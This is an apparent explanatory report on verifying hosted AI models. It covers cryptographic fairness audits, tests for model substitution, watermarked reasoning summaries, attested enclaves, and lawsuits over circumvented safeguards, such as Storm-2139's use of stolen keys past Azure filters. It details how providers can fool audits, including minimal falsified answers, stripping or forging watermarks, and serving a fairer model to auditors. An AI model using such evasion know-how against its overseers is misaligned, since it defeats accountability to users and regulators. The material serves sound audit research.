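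An ordinary audit of this kind is easy to cheat. With 200 people from each group, changing one answer moves that group's approval rate by half a percentage point. A provider whose gap between the two groups' approval rates is one percentage point over the limit can pass by falsifying only two of the 400 answers.

An auditor can plant canaries, which are cases whose correct answers the auditor knows. If the provider falsifies m of n answers and the auditor uses k canaries, the chance of catching at least one false answer is 1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ, where q is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a canary. With two false answers in 400, five canaries and q = 0.8, the chance is about 2%.

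Godinot and colleagues call their protocol R²esPIR. It works as follows:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate cases.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them and stores the answers in a table. It sends the auditor a cryptographic digest of the table, which allows the auditor to detect any later change to the answers.
3. The auditor picks a random sample of the cases, adds the canaries and retrieves only those answers. The provider cannot see which ones the auditor has picked.
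4. The auditor calculates the gap and checks the canaries.

The third step uses private information retrieval, a technique for reading an entry in someone else's database without revealing which entry it is. In essence, the auditor sends an encrypted row of zeros with a single one marking the position of the answer it wants. The provider combines the encrypted row with its table and returns a result that only the auditor can decrypt. The auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit of the same size, which matters to a provider with trade secrets.

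### How much harder cheating becomes

The provider no longer knows which answers the auditor will look at, so it has to make the whole candidate set look fair. Godinot and colleagues calculate that a provider can pass with probability at least 1 − δ by falsifying this many answers:

(d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

Here d is the model's true gap on the candidate set, n_min is the size of the smaller group in the auditor's sample, and N_min is its size in the candidate set. The square root is a safety margin in case the random sample happens to look less fair than the whole set.

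Godinot and colleagues present this number as the least effort that cheating requires. Their proof shows only that the safety margin is enough for the provider to pass, not that the provider needs all of it. A provider willing to accept a smaller margin could pass with fewer false answers.

They tested the protocol in simulations on three public datasets, covering credit card defaults, criminal reoffending (COMPAS) and hate speech on social media (HateDay). In each simulation the provider tried to hide half of its model's gap. These are three of the seven results, with 50 canaries:

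| Data and groups compared | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, hidden questions | Detected, ordinary audit | Detected, hidden questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| Credit card defaults, gender | 38 | 152 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
| HateDay, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the questions made the provider falsify about four times as many answers. The share of false answers only doubled, because the candidate set was twice the size of the auditor's sample. The chance that canaries detect the falsification depends on this share.

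Even the doubling depends on the generous assumption that the provider would remove the gap completely. Godinot and colleagues assumed this because, in all seven experiments, the safety margin in the formula was larger than the tolerance, so even a gap of zero would not have satisfied the formula. A real cheating provider would probably stop earlier. In the COMPAS race experiment, a rough estimate based on ordinary sampling error is that about 95 false answers would give the provider an 80% chance of passing. With fifty canaries, the auditor would then catch the provider about 75% of the time, which is still better than in the ordinary audit but well short of 90%.

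Enlarging the candidate set would not help much, because the provider would have to falsify more answers but roughly the same share of them. Using more canaries would help, as would using groups closer in size. In the HateDay data, the smaller group made up only 8% of the cases, so the provider could hide the gap with a few changes and usually escaped detection.

The cryptography is fast. After some preparation, retrieving one answer took about 28 milliseconds from a 128-megabyte database and about 3.6 seconds from an 8-gigabyte one. The provider also has to run its model on every candidate case, which takes little computation for a loan model but could take a lot for a large language model.

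A more serious limitation is that the digest commits the provider to a table of answers without showing which model produced them. A provider could generate the answers with a fairer model than the one it uses for real customers. Only the canaries can reveal this, and only if the auditor collected their answers from the public service without being recognised. The protocol therefore makes it harder for a provider to tailor answers to an audit, but the auditor still has to query the service covertly.

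The method should extend to other measures of fairness and to models that choose among several categories. Chatbots would be harder to audit this way than loan models because a chatbot may word the same answer differently each time, so a canary that comes back with different wording would not prove that the provider had cheated.

### Testing whether the named model is answering

An auditor who has the weights of the named model can compare a hosted service with a copy running on the auditor's own computer. But honest providers run the same model in different ways. They may use a different temperature (a setting that controls how varied the answers are), discourage repetition or add their own system prompt, often without documenting it. An auditor who makes only a simple comparison can mistake any of these changes for a different model.

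Mei and colleagues designed their test to allow for such differences. The auditor sends ordinary prompts to the service and uses the local copy to calculate how surprising each answer is, given the probabilities the model assigns to each token. The score for an answer is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √Σσₜ²

where sₜ is the surprise of token t, Hₜ is the surprise the model would produce on average at that point, and σₜ² is its variance. An answer that the named model wrote should usually score near zero. The auditor then finds the temperature that brings the scores of the whole batch closest to zero overall, which removes most of the effect of honest settings, since these tend to shift all the answers together. Answers from a different model tend to stand out individually, so the auditor counts those that still score above 3. If there are more than honest settings would explain, the service fails.

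Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 services that they had classed as honest from published specifications and a short check. No service failed more than 6.9% of its simulated audits. To measure detection, they mixed in 10% of answers from other models and gave the auditor 200 queries. The median detection rate across 16 combinations of model and settings was 99%. A test costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes a few minutes on a graphics processor.

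The detection rate depended heavily on how similar the two models were. The test almost always detected models from another company at this rate of substitution. When the service mixed in the previous version of the same Qwen model, the test usually detected 33% to 69% of cases. With long answers from one deployment of that older version, the test detected at most 7% of cases, even when a quarter of the answers came from it. By the simple formula, an auditor has a 95% chance of receiving an answer from the substitute within 29 queries, so most of the difficulty is recognising it.

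Mei and colleagues also ran the rank-based test and an older method on short answers, allowing for the same range of honest settings. Neither method detected any of the 10% substitutions. But the researchers adapted both methods themselves and work for a company, TokenRhythm Technologies, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

This test suits open-weight models that many companies host. Outsiders cannot use it on Fable 5 because they do not have the weights, but a regulator with access to the weights could.

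A cheaper option for closed models is to check whether the service has changed since an earlier test. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two tokens. A slight change to the model can make one of the tokens noticeably more likely, so repeating these prompts is a sensitive test. It reportedly costs a thirtieth as much as existing methods. An auditor could collect such prompts during an audit and repeat them daily afterwards. The test would probably have missed Fable 5's hidden safeguard, though, unless some of the prompts happened to concern AI development.

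### A watermark in the reasoning summary

Some services show users a short summary of the model's reasoning alongside the answer. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) use this summary to carry a hidden mark that identifies the model.

Before the service opens, an auditor assigns each model a secret set of tokens, about 30% of the vocabulary, and trains a small add-on that makes the model favour its own set when it writes summaries. The final answer does not carry this mark, and its quality hardly changes. Anyone with the secret key can count the favoured tokens in a summary to judge whether it came from the named model.

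Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four small open models, with the threshold set so that 1% of genuine summaries would fail. On average it detected 99.9% of substitutions on mathematics problems, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on programming. The lowest detection rate for any pair of models was 87.4%.

A false-alarm rate of 1% per summary is high if substitution is rare. Suppose a provider swaps the model for 1% of 10,000 requests about general subjects. The test would correctly flag about 98 of the 100 swapped summaries and wrongly flag about 99 of the 9,900 genuine ones. About half of all flags would then be wrong, so an auditor should look at the rate of flags over many requests before accusing the provider.

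A determined provider can also defeat the method. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote the summaries by translating them through another language, average detection on mathematics fell to 79%, and to 57.4% for the worst pair. Rewriting removes the mark, but a dishonest provider would rather forge it. Zhang and colleagues also trained substitute models to imitate marked summaries, and in the worst case the test accepted 62.9% of the forgeries.

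The method also depends on the provider agreeing to run the add-on, and it checks only the summary. If the service generates answers and summaries separately, a provider could use the named model for the summary and a cheaper one for the answer. Hardware attestation could cover both the summary and the answer.

### What each result establishes

| Method | What the auditor needs | What the result supports | What it leaves open |
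|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating sensitive prompts (Chauvin and colleagues) | Answers from an earlier test | The service has changed since then | Which model is running, and whether the change matters |
| Counting surprising answers (Mei and colleagues) | The named model's weights | Too many answers differ from what the named model would write | Whether a service that passes is mixing in a very similar model |
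| Marked summaries (Zhang and colleagues) | The provider's cooperation and a secret key | The named model probably wrote the summary | Which model wrote the answer |
| Hidden questions (Godinot and colleagues) | Power to impose the procedure, and canaries | A measured property, such as a small gap between groups, holds for the answers supplied | Whether the same model serves the public, except as far as the canaries show |

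Auditors often need the last kind of result more than the others. A bank's customers, for example, care whether the loan model treats them fairly and may not mind which version is running. Identity tests are useful when an earlier audit measured something that is too expensive to measure again, such as a model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

### Telling deceit from updates and noise

A failed test does not show that the provider was dishonest. When Mei and colleagues left repetition settings out of their range of honest configurations, their test flagged the model developer's own service in 26.9% of audits of short answers. Even the full test nearly always flagged long answers from one provider that adds its own system prompt and openly documents doing so.

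Different hardware and software can also change a model's answers slightly, even with identical weights and settings. An auditor can estimate this noise by running the named model on several systems and seeing how much the answers vary. A difference within that range is not evidence of substitution.

Compression is a harder case because researchers disagree about whether a compressed model counts as a different one. Providers often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer digits, which makes it cheaper to run and changes its behaviour a little. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* lists this among the ways a provider might cheat, Mei and colleagues include it among honest settings, and Zhang and colleagues treat the compressed version as the same model but test for it separately. For an audit, this disagreement matters less than whether the findings still hold, and they may not,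 because compression can weaken safeguards. Auditors should therefore record the numerical precision of the model they tested, so that a later change of precision prompts a new check.

Routine updates usually reach everyone at about the same time and often appear in the provider's release notes. To check whether it is getting special treatment, the auditor can send the same prompts at the same time from its known account and from accounts that the provider has no reason to connect with it. If the known account keeps getting better answers, an update for all users cannot explain the difference.

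Staged releases complicate the comparison between known audit accounts and undercover ones, because providers often try a new version on some users first. Anthropic, for example, ran trials that compared models on real conversations before it released Fable 5. Using several accounts of each kind reduces the problem. If a provider assigns half its accounts to a new version at random, the chance that all five known audit accounts get it and none of five undercover accounts do is 1 in 1,024.

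A consistent difference of this kind would be strong evidence that the provider treats auditors differently, but it would not show who decided that or why. An investigator would need the provider's routing rules and change records to find out. On 10 June, an auditor with access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could perhaps have shown that Fable 5 gave worse answers about training pipelines, but would have needed the system card to learn that Anthropic had weakened those answers on purpose.

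## Two lawsuits over circumvented safeguards

Investigators can sometimes get a provider's change records or conversation logs through a court. In two American lawsuits, such records bear on who is responsible after someone gets past an AI system's safeguards or breaks its rules. In one, Microsoft sued people it accuses of breaking into its service. In the other, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI. Both companies blame someone else for the harm, and both hold many of the records needed to check their claims.

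### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI Service. On 19 December 2024 it filed a lawsuit in a federal court in Virginia against ten people it had not yet identified, as reported in CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures*. It accused them of using stolen customer credentials and custom software to enter the service and generate harmful content.

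Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes three roles in the group, which the company calls Storm-2139. Some members made the tools, others adapted and supplied them, often at several prices, and users generated the images. Many were sexual images of celebrities, made without their consent. Microsoft left the celebrities' names, the prompts and the images out of its filings to avoid spreading them further.

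In Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company relies on federal statutes about computer hacking, copyright, trademarks and organised crime, and on two claims under Virginia law. None of its claims relies on a law about AI safeguards. In its hacking claim, Microsoft alleges that the defendants entered its computers without authorisation. In its copyright claim, it argues that customers' access keys protect its software, including the content filters, which it describes as creative works.

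Both claims rely heavily on the stolen credentials, so the case may settle little about a paying customer who uses prompts to bypass a model's safeguards from their own account. Microsoft's more obvious claim against that customer would be for breach of its contract, which forbids customers to "work around any technical limitations" in a product.

In the amended complaint, Microsoft accuses three of the seven users only of gaining unlawful access. It says they do not appear to have generated anything that broke its rules.

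### Why the records pointed to the wrong customer

A customer's software can identify itself to the Azure service by sending an API key, a string of 52 random letters and numbers, with each request. The service treats anyone who sends a valid key as the customer who owns it. Microsoft stores prompts and generated content for up to 30 days, separated by customer, so it stores requests made with a stolen key among the customer's own.

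The log accurately records which key someone used, and it misleads only readers who assume that the key's owner was the person who used it. A tamper-evident log would not prevent this mistake, because it would contain the same entry.

Microsoft looks for abuse in each customer's pattern of use, so an innocent company whose key was stolen could receive a warning about a stranger's images. Once its staff confirm a problem, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain. In serious cases it can suspend access. Microsoft does not say whether any of the companies whose keys the group allegedly stole received such a warning.

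In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using customers' keys to generate prohibited content. It investigated and found that the keys were stolen, some of them from companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. It does not know exactly how the thieves obtained them all. The prohibited content seems to have led Microsoft to the theft, so a thief who generated only harmless pictures might have gone unnoticed for longer.

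A customer can defend itself with its own records. Suppose its software logged 1,200 requests on a day when Microsoft received 1,700 under the customer's key. The other 500 came from somewhere else, which could be an employee's private laptop or a thief's computer in another country. Telling these apart requires a login tied to a person. Microsoft advises customers to stop using keys in live systems and switch to its identity service, with access set by each person's role.

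### How Microsoft identified the defendants

The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group depended on, and the filings became public on 10 January 2025, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Members of the group then discussed the lawsuit on channels that Microsoft was monitoring and speculated about who the unnamed defendants were. One post gave what its writer claimed was the real name behind an alias, and another linked to a matching LinkedIn profile.

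Several suspected members also emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Others published the lawyers' names and personal details, in some cases with photographs.

By 27 February, Microsoft was ready to name four people, who it says appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had traced another to Illinois but dropped its civil claims against that person to avoid complicating any criminal case. It also said it was preparing to refer suspects to police in the United States and abroad.

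Accusations from inside a group can be useful leads, but they are weak evidence. A member who names someone else may be diverting suspicion, and a name in an anonymous post may belong to someone who wasn't involved. Microsoft says it identified the people behind the aliases through its investigation and discovery, the legal process for obtaining evidence, but its account of the facts includes little of the evidence linking each alias to a person.

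The group's own servers may hold records that connect an image to a particular user, whereas Microsoft's log had only the stolen key. According to the complaint, the group's software logged users' prompts and saved the images they generated. Microsoft does not say how many of these records it obtained. One person who emailed Microsoft's lawyers claimed that a single service in the network had more than 3,500 users, so the seven users in the lawsuit may be a very small sample.

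The lawsuit has stopped at least part of the operation, but there is no sign of a public finding on who did what. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its operations that runs to June 2026, lists only the seizure for this case. It includes prison sentences from another case, so it would probably include a judgment or conviction in this one if there had been one.

### The claim against OpenAI and its defence

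Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August, arguing that ChatGPT had encouraged him. According to the caption of their *First Amended Complaint*, they are suing for themselves and as their son's legal successors.

In its November response, OpenAI argued that if anything could be called the cause of the death, the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*). PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the company also cited its terms of use, which require users to follow policies against using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

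By the end of November 2025, both sides had set out their positions. A defendant uses a response like this to list the defences it wants to keep available, so the filing does not establish that Adam misused the product or that misuse caused his death.

"Unauthorised" means something different in each case. Microsoft says the defendants had no right to use the accounts at all. According to press reports, OpenAI argues that a user broke the rules of its service. OpenAI wrote those rules, and proving that a user broke them would not show whether the system was safe.

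The family's lawyer called OpenAI's response "disturbing", PC Gamer reports. The family had in effect already answered it in August, when they said that Adam began using ChatGPT in September 2024 as millions of other teenagers do, mainly for help with schoolwork. On this account, he was an ordinary user and the danger came from how the product behaved towards him.

### Foreseeable misuse

American product liability law generally expects manufacturers to allow for misuse they could reasonably have foreseen. Only one of the five terms in OpenAI's plea, "unforeseeable use", addresses this directly, because a use can be forbidden and unintended but still predictable. Car makers, for example, can predict that some drivers will speed.

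The usage policy that OpenAI cites may count against it on this point, because a company that bans a use has evidently anticipated it. OpenAI could reply that anticipating a broad category of misuse is different from anticipating particular events, and that a company should not be worse off for writing a sensible rule. That reply has some force when a user goes to great lengths to get round a safeguard, but much less when the system simply answers a forbidden request.

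Relying on the usage policy as a defence raises a further difficulty, because safeguards exist to block requests that only users who break the policy would make. If a user's breach were a complete defence, a provider could never be liable for a safeguard that failed to block those requests.

Courts will probably have to look at how much effort the user made to get around the safeguard, what the provider could tell about the user, and whether a better safeguard was practical. Making providers liable for every circumvention would lead them to refuse many more conversations, including some with people who badly need to talk. Anthropic's wide safety margin for Fable 5 had a similar effect on programmers with harmless requests, though much less was at stake for them.

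Foreseeability also affects how providers regard audits. If an auditor finds a jailbreak before release, a later claimant can use the report to show that the provider knew of the weakness. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company not to search too thoroughly for weaknesses. Judging providers by what they could have known, as well as what they knew, would make that advice much less attractive.

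### What investigators need

When a system gives a harmful answer, the user may have bypassed a safeguard, the provider may have supplied a defective one, or an outsider may have been using the account. To tell these apart, investigators need to know who was using the account, what the user and the system each wrote, and which configuration was running. They also need a copy of each record that neither the user nor the provider could have altered.

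In a hypothetical case, a tutoring company's account with an AI provider produces a harmful answer. The company suspects an intruder, the provider suspects a pupil, and the pupil's parents suspect the system.

| If this is missing | Investigators may still know | They cannot conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Account identity | What someone asked and how the system replied | Whether a pupil, an employee or an intruder sent the request |
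| Full transcript | Who was logged in and which version was running | Whether the system answered a plain request or gave way only after many attempts |
| Configuration in force | Who asked, and what the system replied | Whether the safeguard failed, or somebody had weakened it or switched it off |
| Protected copies | What the available records contain | Whether those records are complete and unaltered |

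A safeguard failure can have more than one cause. For example, an intruder may use a stolen key to get past a safeguard that the provider weakened the week before. Investigators who stop looking once they find the stolen key will miss the defect in the safeguard.

Identity is the main gap in Microsoft's case. In its plea, OpenAI assumes that Adam was the user, so that dispute depends much more on the conversations and on how the system was set up at the time.

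The transcript has to be complete because even accurate extracts can mislead. A provider could quote every warning from a long conversation, while a claimant could quote every harmful reply from the same one. A reader needs the order to see whether the warnings came before the harm and whether the system kept to them. Sometimes no transcript exists. For example, Microsoft lets approved customers switch off its abuse monitoring for confidential work, and then it stores none of their prompts or answers.

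With the configuration and the transcript, investigators can replay the conversation to see whether the system gives the same answer. A model's answers vary, so one replay is not enough. If the harmful answer comes up on average once in 50 runs, investigators need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Replaying the conversation on a newer version can give the wrong answer, because the provider may have fixed the fault since. In March 2026, a federal judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs from before it added a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Output from the filtered system would have been weak evidence of what the earlier one did.

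Protected copies matter even when everyone is honest, because providers delete data on a schedule. Microsoft sued almost five months after it discovered the abuse. Under its own 30-day limit, the conversations from July would have been deleted long before then unless someone had set them aside. The Raines sued about four months after their son's death.

A provider could preserve the relevant records as soon as it learns of a serious incident, and give their hashes to a court or an outside firm without having to share the conversation. The hashes would not show whether the provider had left anything out at the start.

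### Third parties, fault and modification in EU law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) rewrote the rules on compensation for people harmed by defective products. It treats software as a product, so it covers commercial AI systems. After a correction of May 2026, it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording used 9 December, which some summaries still give. That left a gap of one day, because the old rules cover products released before 9 December.

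Under Article 13, the company's liability to the injured person stays the same if a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. If the injured person's own fault contributed, a court may reduce the compensation or refuse it.

If a defective safeguard and a thief with a stolen key together cause someone €100,000 of damage, the provider owes the victim the full amount, even if a judge thinks the thief is mostly to blame. The provider can only try to recover some of it from the thief under national law. If the victim was partly at fault instead, the judge could award less. In both cases the victim first has to show that the product was defective, because a third party's attack does not by itself make the provider liable.

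A European court deciding a case like the Raines' would therefore have to consider whether the user was at fault, which is a delicate question when the user is a distressed teenager. Breaking the terms of use would not settle it, because under Article 15 a company cannot use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to the injured person. The court would also have to consider "reasonably foreseeable use" and the needs of the intended users when deciding whether the product was defective.

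Companies can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge", though member states may restrict this defence. The defence depends on what could have been discovered, so a provider that avoided testing its safeguards could not rely on its own ignorance.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market or into service counts as its manufacturer. Product safety law defines which modifications are substantial. Where it sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and it creates or increases a hazard.

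A firm that removed the safeguards from an open model and sold the result could well meet this definition. It would not be liable for a defect in a part of the model that its change did not affect. But the rule covers only commercial supply or use, so it would not cover a hobbyist who alters a model at home, or probably most people who post altered models for free.

The original developer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after release. A victim might respond that a safeguard anyone can remove in ten minutes was defective from the start. Courts have not yet tested that argument under the new rules.

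That defence is much weaker for a hosted model. A manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates, and remains liable for defects that arise from software within its control. A company in xAI's position would probably struggle to argue that its chatbot was safe when released and that an employee later made it unsafe.

Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of personal data, and the resulting financial losses. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so a person shown in a fake sexual image might have a claim if a defect in the system contributed to that harm. If a thief used a company's key, the company would have to rely on other law.

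The directive also lets a court order the company to disclose relevant records once a claim looks plausible, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose them, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

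These rules help the claimant when a provider withholds its logs, but may help less when the logs no longer exist. The duty to disclose covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a provider that deleted a conversation on schedule could argue that it has nothing to disclose. An injured person generally has three years to sue after discovering the damage, the defect and who is liable, and by then the provider may have deleted the conversation that would decide the case.

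## A proposal to make audits verifiable with sealed hardware

Courts and auditors would have less to reconstruct after an incident if every answer came with proof of which model produced it. *Attestable Audits*, a June 2025 paper by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, proposes a way to supply that proof. The audit runs inside sealed hardware, which signs the result for publication. The public service then runs in the same kind of hardware, so users can check that they are using the audited model.

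The design is for parties who do not trust each other. The provider wants to keep its weights secret, the auditor wants to keep the test questions from the provider, and both may be using someone else's computers.

### Sealed hardware and attestation

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed area of a processor that is meant to stop the machine's owner from reading or altering its contents. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the processor encrypts the enclave's data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. This is meant to protect the data and code even from someone who has taken over the operating system.

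Outsiders cannot look inside an enclave, so they rely on attestation, the hardware's signed statement of what it is running. It works like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key, as Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) describes. NVIDIA says that it fuses the key into its Blackwell processors at the factory and that no software can read it.
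2. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the firmware and software that it loads. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
3. The chip signs the measurements, together with any data that the program inside adds, such as a hash of the model's weights.
4. The user's software checks the certificate and the signature, then compares the measurements with those of a program that it already trusts.

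The statement also has to be recent. Otherwise, a provider could start the approved program, save the signed statement and run something else the next day. To prevent this, the checker can send a new random number that the chip must include in the statement it signs.

### From the provider's model to the user's answer

Schnabl and colleagues divide the work into three stages. The first is optional and prepares a smaller version of a model that is too large for the audit enclave. The provider encrypts the model so that only an attested enclave can open it. The enclave compresses the model, hashes both versions and signs a statement that the compressed version came from the original.

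In the audit stage, the provider sends the enclave the encrypted model, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the tests in a sandbox, a closed-off area that keeps the code under test from interfering with anything outside it. It then signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the audit to the score, and publishes the statement in a public register. The chip must sign the score too, or a provider could attach a better score to a genuine signature. The paper's text includes the score in the signed statement, but the pseudocode for this step lists only the two hashes.

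In the last stage, a new enclave downloads the statements from the register and the provider loads the model to be used. The enclave hashes the model and shuts down if the hash does not match. If it matches, the user sends an encrypted prompt and receives an answer with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

The preparation stage lets a provider audit the compressed model and then offer the full one, on the grounds that the compressed model approximates it. This is a weak point, because the signed statement proves where the compressed model came from but not that the two models would get the same score.

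### Six goals and two kinds of attacker

Schnabl and colleagues set six security goals:

- Model verifiability: the signed statement includes hashes of the weights and the code.
- Audit verifiability: each result belongs to a particular approved version of the audit.
- Confidentiality: the weights and the test questions stay secret, so the provider cannot prepare its model for the questions.
- Transparency: the register holds the hashes of the model, the audit and the enclave's software, and anyone can rebuild that software from published instructions.
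- Statelessness: each user's session starts in a fresh enclave with empty memory, so nothing carries over from an earlier conversation.
- Output verifiability: users can confirm that an answer came from the audited model.

The proposal addresses attackers on the network, who can intercept, alter or forge messages, and attackers with physical or administrator access to the machine, who might copy its memory or return it to an earlier state. It relies on the enclave's isolation and encryption to stop the second group. It assumes that the hardware's maker is honest and excludes attacks that only block the service.

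That last exclusion means a dishonest provider that controls the machine can cut the power before the enclave publishes a bad score. However, the enclave publishes a first statement when it starts, so the register would contain a record of an audit that began but never finished. Someone should be responsible for asking about unfinished audits.

Statelessness also makes accountability harder, because the provider keeps no conversations. Anthropic retains Fable 5's conversations for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and under this design it would have to add a log to do so. Users hold the evidence instead, and Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a user could take a signed answer to a regulator to prove a shortcoming in the audit. This works well for a user whom the system has harmed, but an attacker who used it to harm others has no reason to keep the proof.

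### One changed weight

Suppose a company offers pharmacists a small chatbot, and an auditor tests it with 500 harmful requests. The register entry, with invented four-character hashes, looks like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Weights | 6d2f |
| Audit code and questions | e905 |
| Enclave software | 18bc |
| Result | Refused 488 of 500 requests |

On Monday the service starts in an enclave, which hashes the weights, gets 6d2f and opens for questions. A pharmacist asks about a drug interaction. Her app receives the answer and a signed statement, and checks that:

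- the signature traces back to the chip maker's certificate
- the enclave's software is 18bc
- the register lists 6d2f with the stated result
- the statement contains the question she asked and the answer she received.

Suppose an engineer changes one of the model's eight billion weights from 0.0131 to 0.0132. The hash of the weights is now f83b, which doesn't match the audited model's hash, 6d2f. The enclave compares the two and shuts down before anyone can ask the model a question. The pharmacist's app receives no valid statement, so it warns her that she has not reached the audited model.

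The engineer could run the altered model on an ordinary server, but its answers would have no enclave signature. If he edits the enclave's software to skip the comparison, the chip's measurement of that software is no longer 18bc and the app rejects it. He can't reuse Monday's signed statement either, because it contains Monday's question and answer. He can proceed legitimately only if the auditor tests f83b and publishes a new entry.

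The check would fail in the same way if someone had removed every safeguard. The check also depends on the pharmacist's app. A provider that writes the app can leave the check out, so the hospital or another independent party should supply the checking software.

### Which parts the hash covers

Whether the check detects a change depends on which parts of the system someone chose to hash:

| Event | Only the weights hashed | Weights, system prompt, classifier and settings hashed |
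|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps or alters the weights | Caught | Caught |
| An employee changes the system prompt | Missed | Caught |
| An employee disables the classifier | Missed | Caught |
| A user finds a jailbreak | Missed | Missed |
| A thief uses a stolen account | Missed | Missed |

The Cambridge design hashes the weights and measures the enclave's software, but has no separate hash for a system prompt or a classifier. If engineers build the prompt into the enclave's software, any edit changes the measurement. If they load it from outside, as they do the weights, the signed statement does not cover the prompt. A company in xAI's position could then pass every check even after someone rewrote its chatbot's instructions.

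A provider can close this gap by hashing each part separately and then hashing the results together:

h = H(h_weights, h_prompt, h_classifier, h_settings)

A change to any part changes h. If the register also lists the four separate hashes, users can see which part changed. If only the prompt has changed, an auditor can keep the findings about the model's knowledge and repeat the refusal tests.

Some parts are difficult to hash. A chatbot that searches the web reads pages that change often, and a tool on another company's server may change without notice. The enclave can record which tool the model used, but not what software the tool's owner was running, unless that software also runs in an enclave.

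A jailbreak passes the check because nobody has altered anything. The answer is still harmful even though the signed statement is true, but the user now has proof that the audited model gave it. A stolen account passes because attestation lets the user verify the machine but doesn't verify the user. If Microsoft's service had used attestation, the people with stolen keys would have received valid proofs.

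### The prototype and its costs

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Nitro Enclaves, the sealed environments that Amazon rents out through its cloud business, AWS. They used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, compressed to four bits per weight to fit the available memory. They sent the model 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, XSum asks for summaries of news articles, and ToxicChat contains messages that may provoke offensive answers.

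The compressed model in the enclave answered 51.4% of the MMLU questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor. The compressed model gave toxic answers to 2.4% of the ToxicChat prompts, and the uncompressed model to 2.6%. The same compressed model scored 52.6% and 48.6% on MMLU in two runs without an enclave, so the enclave did not cause the drop in accuracy. The weights were identical in those two runs, so a score can vary by 4 percentage points by chance.

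A signed score is no more informative than the test behind it. Only 1.78% of ToxicChat's prompts are jailbreak attempts, so a sample of 500 would typically contain about nine. The signature would prove that the model got this score, but the score is very weak evidence of how well the model would withstand a determined attacker.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
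| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, eight cores, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| No enclave, graphics processor | 202 | $0.12 |

With the same number of cores, the enclave was only 10% slower. It cost 2.2 times as much, mainly because it needed a larger machine. Most of the expense came from using ordinary processors, which are poorly suited to language models. At these speeds, generating 100,000 tokens takes about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the graphics processor.

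Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but this figure matches the four-core machine without an enclave. In their measurements, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor ($5.80 against $0.12).

An auditor might accept a 48-fold increase in running costs for one short test. But users get their proof only if the provider also runs the everyday service in enclaves, and hardly any provider would accept such an increase there. Schnabl and colleagues expected graphics processors with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to about five times, though these could not yet protect several processors together.

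The hardware has since improved. NVIDIA now says it can protect up to eight processors together and that sealed models run at up to 98% of normal speed. Those are the seller's best-case figures, but even a much larger slowdown would be acceptable. In October 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave announced plans to extend such protection across processors and the links between them. Developers also have a commercial reason to adopt sealed hardware, since it can keep customers' data and the developers' own weights secret. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes a system designed for this purpose.

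### Signed model files

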